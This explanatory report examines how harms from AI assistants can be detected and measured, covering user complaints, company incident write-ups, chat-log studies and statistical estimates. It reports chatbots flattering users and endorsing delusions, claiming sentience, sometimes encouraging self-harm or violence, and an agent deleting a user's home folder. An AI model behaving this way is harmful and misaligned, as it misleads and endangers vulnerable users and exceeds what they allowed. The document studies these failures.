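Facebook's stated reason was privacy. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and information about why people saw particular ads, some of which wasn't public. Clark said it also collected data about users who hadn't installed it or agreed to take part, and that it evaded Facebook's detection systems. According to Clark, Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension, and they had declined an offer of other data on election advertising.

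The researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, replied that they collected identifying information only about advertisers. In NYU Tandon's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*, they called privacy a pretext for suppressing inconvenient research. The Office of Senator Warner (2021) pointed out in a letter that independent researchers had also found that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad. Both sides' statements could be literally true, because advertisers are also Facebook users who hadn't installed the extension.

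Facebook had also said it was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not require the shutdown and that Facebook had since acknowledged this. The senator's letter quotes Levine as saying that the order allows exceptions for good-faith research.

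A German organisation, AlgorithmWatch, had closed a similar project a few weeks earlier. More than 1,500 people had installed its browser add-on, which copied their Instagram feeds. AlgorithmWatch wrote in *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* that the project showed Instagram favoured pictures of people showing skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, said the project broke its terms of service. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that Facebook spoke of moving to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch didn't resolve the issue. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had not threatened to sue and had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

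The privacy concern is easier to defend for Instagram than for the advertisements, because a feed is full of other people's pictures. Conversations with an AI assistant fall in between, because only one person takes part but people tell chatbots a great deal about their partners, relatives and colleagues. A monitoring project could reduce this concern by removing names automatically before anyone reads the text, as The Markup did. Even so, in both disputes Facebook was the subject of the research and also decided whether it could continue.

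### What researchers can demand by law

In its 2021 report, Mozilla asked governments to give researchers access to platforms' data and to protect those who collect data by other means. The European Union has since granted much of the first request through its Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to society can access these services' public data. Since October 2025, they can also request non-public data if a national regulator approves them. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data safe. The rules cover an AI assistant only if the Commission designates it or a part of it, such as its search function.

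People in the EU also have the right to request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they could then donate. But Calacci and colleagues report that when Worker Info Exchange, a group in London, tried to pool drivers' data through such requests, the platforms didn't comply.

As of 2026, US federal law gives researchers no general right to access platforms' data. Some state and city rules cover particular industries. Colorado has one such law, and New York and Chicago require data from rideshare companies. Mozilla noted in 2021 that it was unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, applied to public-interest research. Even when collecting data isn't a crime, a company can close a researcher's account or sue over its terms of service.

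Having volunteers download their own chat histories and pass them on avoids much of this risk, because researchers don't have to collect anything from the company's website. But the histories cover only the people who volunteered. To find out how many people use an assistant, how much they use it and which version they have, American researchers still depend mostly on what the company chooses to publish.

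## What have users' reports about AI assistants shown so far?

People who use AI assistants already report problems on social media, through feedback buttons and to support groups. Companies have checked some of these complaints against internal records that outsiders can't see, and published what they found. These published checks are the nearest equivalent so far to checking an influenza survey against laboratory tests.

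### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, complaints from users helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, early usage data and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

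The fault in ChatGPT was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It praised virtually any idea and supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Dai and colleagues, who propose a public reporting system for AI, cite posts in which the chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the earth is flat. Some users had noticed worse answers to quantitative questions. Others deliberately provoked the model with absurd prompts, so we can't tell from the number of shocking posts how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

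OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with everyone else, the small group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. Although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

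The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes they helped weaken the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval therefore probably contributed to the problem and then helped hide it. A volunteer reporting system that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed the problem too, even with well-chosen volunteers.

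OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early.

### Delusions that built up over weeks

In the same months, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed severe delusions, often spiritual ones, while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not have been the only cause. Dai and colleagues note that these accounts drew no public explanation or decisive action comparable to the rollback. However, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that in August 2025 OpenAI described changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including referrals to crisis lines.

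The responses may have differed partly because of where people posted. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count, showing at a glance that many users had the same complaint. Reddit threads and magazine articles described individual cases, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions.

The other reason, which seems more important, is that OpenAI had no simple remedy for delusions. When sycophancy suddenly increased for everyone, OpenAI could restore the previous version of the model. A delusion that grows over weeks of conversation has no obvious starting date, and there was no earlier version to restore. Changing the model might not have been enough either. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues later studied were with GPT-4o, but they also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with its successor, GPT-5.

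### Complaints of falling quality

Users often report that an assistant has become worse, as many did with Claude in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the problem at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* attributes it to three separate faults: Anthropic's systems were sending some requests to the wrong servers, putting odd characters or broken code into some answers, and choosing lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, about five weeks after the decline began in early August.

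A similar wave of complaints in March and April 2026 concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The company traced them to three changes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
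| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition | It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated changes hid it from staff |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Weeks of tests found no problem, but a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop |

The users were right about all three. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Finding and confirming the cause of the bug took more than a week, and Anthropic published its full explanation about seven weeks after the first change. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes one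 who accused the company of having "pretended nothing was wrong".

Such faults are much easier to find when reports include details about the circumstances. For instance, if a feedback form records whether a session was resumed after a break, analysts can look at resumed sessions separately, much as they can divide vaccine reports by age and sex. Anthropic credits the users who sent reports through its feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. It plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public.

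A dramatic fault can be detected from far fewer reports, because users notice it and can tell what caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given the model full access to their computer without the usual protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Programmers notice when their files disappear and have little doubt about what deleted them.

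### Complaints without a clear cause

In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, increasingly complained that it was performing worse. The complaints began around the launch of a new model on 15 September. OpenAI's usage figures showed no immediate sign of a problem, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how they required all employees to use the same version as customers, improved the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the computer that had run it, and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also looked for anything, such as the software version or type of hardware, that predicted whether users would keep coming back.

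Investigators found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline in Codex, but they did find several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users had also complained that Codex was slow. On average it had become faster, but in some sessions the model kept retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

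Changes in how people used Codex probably explain some of the complaints. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. More sessions were reaching that length, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. People were also using Codex more often and connecting it to more outside tools. So a user could be right that the results had become worse even if the model hadn't changed.

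But the investigators had missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced slow performance to a security step that OpenAI had added to Codex. The step removed settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software, so they used slow substitutes without warning. One of his tests ran 11 times faster once he restored the settings. The fault was hard to see because the step ran before any logging began. It reached users on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI removed it on 9 January 2026, a day after Fitch reported it. It can't explain the general complaints, because it affected only certain computers and arrived two weeks after the new model. Still, it shows that a company can investigate carefully, find no main cause, and miss a real problem, which in this case lasted 100 days.

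Complaints can also be too vague to test directly. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that these complaints led the company to count certain verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 percent since the launch. This didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, when the habit had become more common with another model.

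The second investigation worked because OpenAI could divide the count of "goblin" in each style by the number of answers in that style. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other answers. OpenAI then found that training for this personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures like goblins and that the habit had spread to the model's other answers. By then it had started training the next model, GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

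These cases show that when a company's tests find no fault, that is weak evidence against a wave of complaints. They don't show what share of complaints about quality are justified, because companies decide which investigations to publish and have more reason to explain a fault they've fixed than to announce that their customers were mistaken.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Researchers outside a company can't check its records, but they can study what users post in public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. Few people posted more than once or twice, so a small group of enthusiasts can't account for the results.

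The researchers drew the topics from the posts instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned 128 features and described each post using a few of them. A language model named the features, with names such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". After the researchers removed the irrelevant features, the language model judged which posts matched each of the remaining 86.

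Posts about therapy rose from 0.7 percent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 percent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 percent to a peak of 3.8 percent in April 2025. Only 364 posts covered both topics. In the fitted trends, each topic's share began to climb when OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

That date is imprecise because the model allowed a trend to change direction only on the dates of twelve product releases. The next release after 13 May was on 30 July, so the model would probably have assigned an increase that began in June to one of those two dates. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the increase, and they note that OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April.

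Dai and colleagues also tested whether anyone could have noticed the increase at the time. They used a sequential test, which limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10 percent, no matter how long the monitoring lasted.

One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar and each day bets part of it that the topic has become more common. The odds are set so that, if nothing has changed, the analyst can't expect to make money. In that case, the chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is at most one in ten. Reaching ten dollars is therefore good evidence of a real increase, and the analyst can stop and raise an alarm on whatever day that happens.

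Dai and colleagues set their test to detect an increase of more than 5 percent over the topic's past average. When they ran it on the old posts in order, it raised an alarm about therapy on 29 October 2024, five months before OpenAI published a study of how ChatGPT affects users emotionally and almost six months before the sycophantic update.

However, the researchers selected the therapy feature by hand, knowing that it would turn out to matter. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alarm at about the same time, and it isn't clear that anyone would have thought it important. Monitoring many features at once typically delayed the alarms by only a few weeks, so the statistics were not the main obstacle, but someone would still have had to decide which alarms to pursue. The features also had to be up to date, because the set learned from the first 16 weeks of posts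 never raised an alarm about therapy.

Emotional use of AI assistants was also already publicly known in October 2024. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document about GPT-4o that August, and Dai and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article about AI therapy from four days before the alarm. The posts could have added evidence that this use was growing.

The figures are shares of posts, not of users. If a forum has 100 posts a day, one of them about therapy, and half the other posters stop posting, the share about therapy nearly doubles even if nobody has changed how they use ChatGPT. The total number of posts varied, but not in a way that matched the rise in emotional topics. A harder problem is that people post about what seems new or upsetting, so a topic can grow because more people find it worth discussing.

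The posts also don't measure harm, and many of the people posting evidently thought they were better off. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20 percent told a personal story about how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts.

Some users' attachment to GPT-4o became clear in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with the less warm GPT-5. In the week after the release, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new model, the removal of the old one or lost conversations. At least 406 of these (30 percent) involved emotional use, although OpenAI estimated that such use made up 1.9 percent of messages. Dai and colleagues see this gap as some evidence of how much the relationship mattered to people. It could also mean that people who lost a companion were much more likely to post than people who got worse help with a spreadsheet. Both are probably true, and people's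 attachment would help explain why they were more likely to post.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The Human Line Project, which collects reports of AI-linked delusions, is also a support community for people who say that chatbots have harmed them. Its almost 450 reports show that such cases exist beyond a few famous news stories. Even if all of them concerned ChatGPT, that would be only about one case for every two million of its weekly users. This ratio is a poor estimate of how common such cases are, because nobody knows what share of the people affected have heard of the project, let alone contacted it.

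Reports like these can still show what happened in each case, especially when people share their conversations. Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people, some through the project and others through their own survey, press coverage and word of mouth. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers read samples from the logs and listed recurring behaviours as codes, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. They cut the list from 53 codes to 28, including a user expressing suicidal thoughts and a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then had a language model read each message, along with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well the message matched a code. A message usually counted as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence.

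To check the program, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The program agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. Its agreement with them was 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the humans, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much lower for some codes, including only 0.08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so counts for that code mean very little.

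Two researchers also read every message that the program had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed the false positives, but they couldn't read all the other messages to find those the program had missed.

The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. In 37.5 percent, they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. The study classifies more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but its definition includes restating what the user has said, which is common in conversation and not necessarily flattery.

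When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7 percent and encouraged the thoughts in 33.3 percent. (Elsewhere the study puts encouragement at 17 percent, possibly by confusing the two figures.)

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, after accounting for how far the conversation had already gone. Moore and colleagues suggest such messages may keep people talking. But people who were already deeply involved may have both written romantic messages and stayed longer.

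All these percentages describe 19 people whom the researchers included because their logs showed signs of delusion, so the figures aren't estimates for ordinary users. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots treat almost everyone's ideas as very important, this behaviour can't explain why these 19 people became deluded and others didn't.

### What can be learned without a denominator

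Epidemiologists have a way to investigate causes when they don't know how many people were exposed. In a case-control study, they compare people who have a condition with similar people who don't, and look at what each group did beforehand. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with AI-linked delusions had switched on a chatbot's memory, compared with 30 of 100 similar users without delusions. The odds of having used memory are 60 to 40 in the first group and 30 to 70 in the second, so the odds ratio is:

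(60/40) / (30/70) = 3.5

For a rare condition, this is close to the relative risk, so people who used memory would be about 3.5 times as likely to develop delusions. The calculation doesn't need the total number of users, but it can't show whether the risk rose from one in a million or from one in a thousand. It also can't establish on its own that memory was the cause, because people already becoming attached to a chatbot might have been more likely to switch memory on. And the comparison fails if users with memory are more likely than others to report their delusions.

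Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission and entries in Australia's AI Harms Register also come without a count of the product's users, so they can't provide a rate of harm. They can alert an agency to a kind of harm, help investigators find witnesses and provide cases for a study like this one. Analysts can also compare the mix of complaints about different products. If 60 of 2,000 complaints about one assistant mention delusions, and 10 of 1,000 about its competitors do, the shares are 3 percent and 1 percent. This threefold difference doesn't depend on how many people use each product, as long as users of each are equally inclined to complain about other things. It is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk, because one widely read story about delusions and a particular chatbot could produce the same difference through stimulated reporting.

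Someone also has to look for patterns across the complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lets the public complain about banks and other financial companies, then passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. In their proposal for public reporting on AI, Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, patterns in these complaints have not led to enforcement or new laws, although academics who analysed them together found troubling trends. A register run this way could get one person an answer from an AI company without anyone noticing that hundreds of others had described the same problem.

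## How often do AI assistants harm their users, and can the rate be estimated?

Complaints can show that a harm exists, but estimating its rate also requires knowing how many people or conversations it could have affected. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate both numbers from public sources and to compare one year with the next.

### A question of fixed form

The method starts by asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among a particular group of people or conversations exposed to a particular risk. For example, an analyst might ask how many Americans who consult an assistant about medicines get a wrong dose each year. This fixed form requires the analyst to decide what counts before looking at the data, as a case definition does in an influenza survey.

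The analyst then estimates the exposure and the number of harmful events in each of two periods. An authoritative count is the best source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources such as surveys and company figures, or asks experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst should not give an estimate.

The verdict depends on the direction of two trends.

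| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

A fifth label, "unclassifiable", applies when either trend is too uncertain or too flat to show a clear direction. None of the labels indicates how large a problem is. A "mitigating" harm can still affect more people every year if use grows faster than the product improves.

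### Conversations about self-harm

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many does the assistant encourage these, or fail to discourage them? Mengesha and colleagues found no source that counts such conversations, so they built an estimate in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025.
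2. About 18 percent of them were in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI assistants, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent, gives the US users of all assistants: 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. Each week, 0.15 percent of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
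4. The assistant gives an undesired response in 60 percent of these conversations up to July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, when OpenAI had improved its model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| With an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share undesired | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

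The verdict is "mitigating". To test how firm it was, Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 59 percent, "unclassifiable" 32 percent and "escalating" 10 percent.

If the number of users grew steadily, the same assumptions give roughly 600,000 undesired responses in July 2025 but only about 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024. The yearly totals don't show this drop, because the total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

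The largest assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for every assistant. By December 2025, other companies' assistants accounted for around 40 percent of use, and Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. There is also evidence that products differ. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites a study in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for companion chatbots.

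The estimate also assumes that:

- the 0.15 percent, measured in 2025 among users worldwide, applies to Americans in every week of both years;
- each of these users has one relevant conversation a week;
- web traffic shows how users are divided among assistants;
- nobody uses two assistants.

The last assumption probably inflates the totals. A survey cited by JCOTS found that about half of American adults use chatbots, which would be around 130 million people. Even with teenagers added, this is far below 243 million.

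But errors in the number of users hardly affect the apparent fall in harm per conversation. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the assumed share of undesired responses, so the fall comes almost entirely from the 60, 20 and 8 percent assumed in the fourth step. Those percentages appear to come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. OpenAI chose them because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million could therefore be several times too high.

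The direction of the trend is easier to believe. OpenAI also estimated that bad responses about self-harm in real conversations had fallen by 65 percent since August 2025, close to the 60 percent reduction implied by the assumed fall from 20 to 8 percent. The earlier part of the trend is less certain. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, while a fall from 60 to 8 percent would be an 87 percent reduction.

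### How two incidents became ten thousand

Mengesha and colleagues also searched incident databases to address the same question, hoping to find a lower bound on the true harm. A language model picked out the matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated how many harmful events each one described. It found two entries for 2024, covering two harmful events, both suicides, and 12 entries for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful events.

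Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of this increase. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other is a survey of chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote various harms, including suicide. Neither counts conversations in which an assistant responded badly, so 10,014 isn't a safe minimum. The other ten entries are six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

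The OECD's monitor produced a very different count, with eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Mengesha and colleagues removed those, which left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

They find it somewhat reassuring that the databases point in the same direction as their main estimate. But the OpenAI statement in the AI Incident Database seems to be the same disclosure that supplied the 0.15 percent figure, so the agreement is partly circular. A company that publishes an honest estimate can also look thousands of times more dangerous in the database than one that publishes nothing.

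### News counts and crash reports

For driverless cars, researchers can compare news-based counts with an official record. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025.

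The database recorded up to four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12. Late reporting didn't explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to no more than 0.20, which could have arisen by chance.

Abraham and colleagues then used the same rules to assign every month in each series to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. The study counts 85 months in this period, but its dates span 74, so the exact percentages may need correction. A separate method for finding lasting shifts identified five in the collision reports, only two of which appeared in the news data.

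Part of the disagreement has causes other than news coverage. The database included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge. With so few incidents a month, even a good sample would correlate imperfectly with the full record. But car crashes are sudden, visible and newsworthy, so if a news count can't track them, it is unlikely to track emotional dependence.

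Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles, calculated from the mileage reports, fell, though this could be chance. Mengesha and colleagues found a clearer result in crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. "Mitigating" received a weight of 91 percent here, compared with 59 percent for self-harm.

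Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a formula, should interpret news data. They show that someone who knows the industry can tell from news reports when Cruise, a driverless-car company, arrived in California and when it left. The conclusion is plausible, but this example is a weak test of it because the same team had already analysed the official data.

### How much psychosis would occur by chance?

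Some ChatGPT users would develop psychosis even if the product were harmless. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) pooled studies from several countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If they develop psychosis at the pooled rate, the expected number of first episodes is:

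900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 239,000 a year

This is about 4,600 a week. With 500 million users, the total would be 133,000 a year. The estimate is rough because it depends on the users' ages and where they live. Incidence varies a great deal between places and is highest among young adults.

Many of these people will have talked to ChatGPT shortly before becoming ill, and some will have told it about their delusions. Even several thousand such cases are therefore no evidence that the assistant raises the risk. The Human Line Project has almost 450 reports, which is less than 0.2 percent of the number of first episodes expected in one year.

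By the same calculation, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk by a tenth, there would be about 24,000 extra cases a year. This increase could go unnoticed because the rate would rise from 26.6 to 29.3 per 100,000, which is still within the pooled estimate's margin of error (22.0 to 31.7).

### What the companies have published

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of its users show signs of three problems in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted those percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

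| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The 560,000 includes people who have been ill for years, and they could account for the whole figure. According to the World Health Organization, schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3 percent of people, about four times the share that OpenAI flagged. It is therefore misleading to compare the 560,000 with the number of first episodes of psychosis expected each week among 800 million people, even though it is about 140 times as large.

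Some of the 560,000 may not be ill, because false positives can outnumber true cases when a condition is this rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, for example because they were writing a story about a delusional character, those errors alone would come to 0.05 percent of users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimates depend on OpenAI's internal classifiers, which nobody outside the company has verified.

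Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different because it couldn't occur without the product, so there is no background rate to subtract. But it is unclear how much of the attachment is harmful, because without ChatGPT some of the attached users might have had more human company and others might have had none.

A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share is 0.15 percent if the same users have suicidal conversations every week, and 7.8 percent if they are different people each week.

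OpenAI's February 2026 update described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but gave no new percentages. Anthropic found in 2026 that 0.076 percent of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. That figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07 percent, because OpenAI was counting people who seemed unwell, not conversations that might mislead someone.

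OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. On average, they spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average could be this low even if a minority were heavily affected. If 2 percent of teenagers used it for three hours every day and the rest for 11 minutes, the average would be about 14 minutes.

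OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This doesn't show that the reminders worked, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to compare conversations that had a reminder with similar ones that didn't.

On the same day, outside testers published a much less favourable assessment of ChatGPT's version for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test using more than 4,000 prompts. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked. Tests like this can find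 faulty safeguards, but they can't measure how often real teenagers need those safeguards.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Psychiatric records offer evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies or volunteers. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of patients treated in one region between September 2022 and June 2025 for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with common misspellings. The search covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes, PsyPost reports. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, most often their delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

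The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the 54,000, and the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot, so this percentage is not a rate of harm among chatbot users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used chatbots for mental health, but notes that figures for patients are largely missing. If a quarter of the Danish patients used chatbots, the 38 would be about one in 355 of those users.

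The study counted a case only if a patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the professor behind the study, believes far more cases went undetected. In NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, he also attributes part of the rise in recorded cases to greater awareness among staff. This resembles stimulated reporting, except that the greater awareness is among clinicians rather than the public. A hospital that began asking every patient about chatbots would record many more cases even if no more patients were being harmed.

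According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers say that their study doesn't prove a direct causal link, and that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an incident database, omits both qualifications. It counts the study's 38 patients as one incident, on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

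### Asking people about their friends

Another approach is to ask people about everyone they know, which makes a rare event easier to find. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had developed psychosis linked to AI. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 close contacts, including family, friends and colleagues:

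77 / (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 in 8,100

He rounded this to a yearly incidence of about one in 10,000 under a loose definition. He estimated about one in 100,000 when counting only people who became fully psychotic and had no earlier signs of risk.

If the looser estimate held for 900 million users, there would be 90,000 cases a year, more than a third of the first episodes expected by chance. The strict estimate would give 9,000, or about 4 percent, an increase too small for anyone to notice in national statistics.

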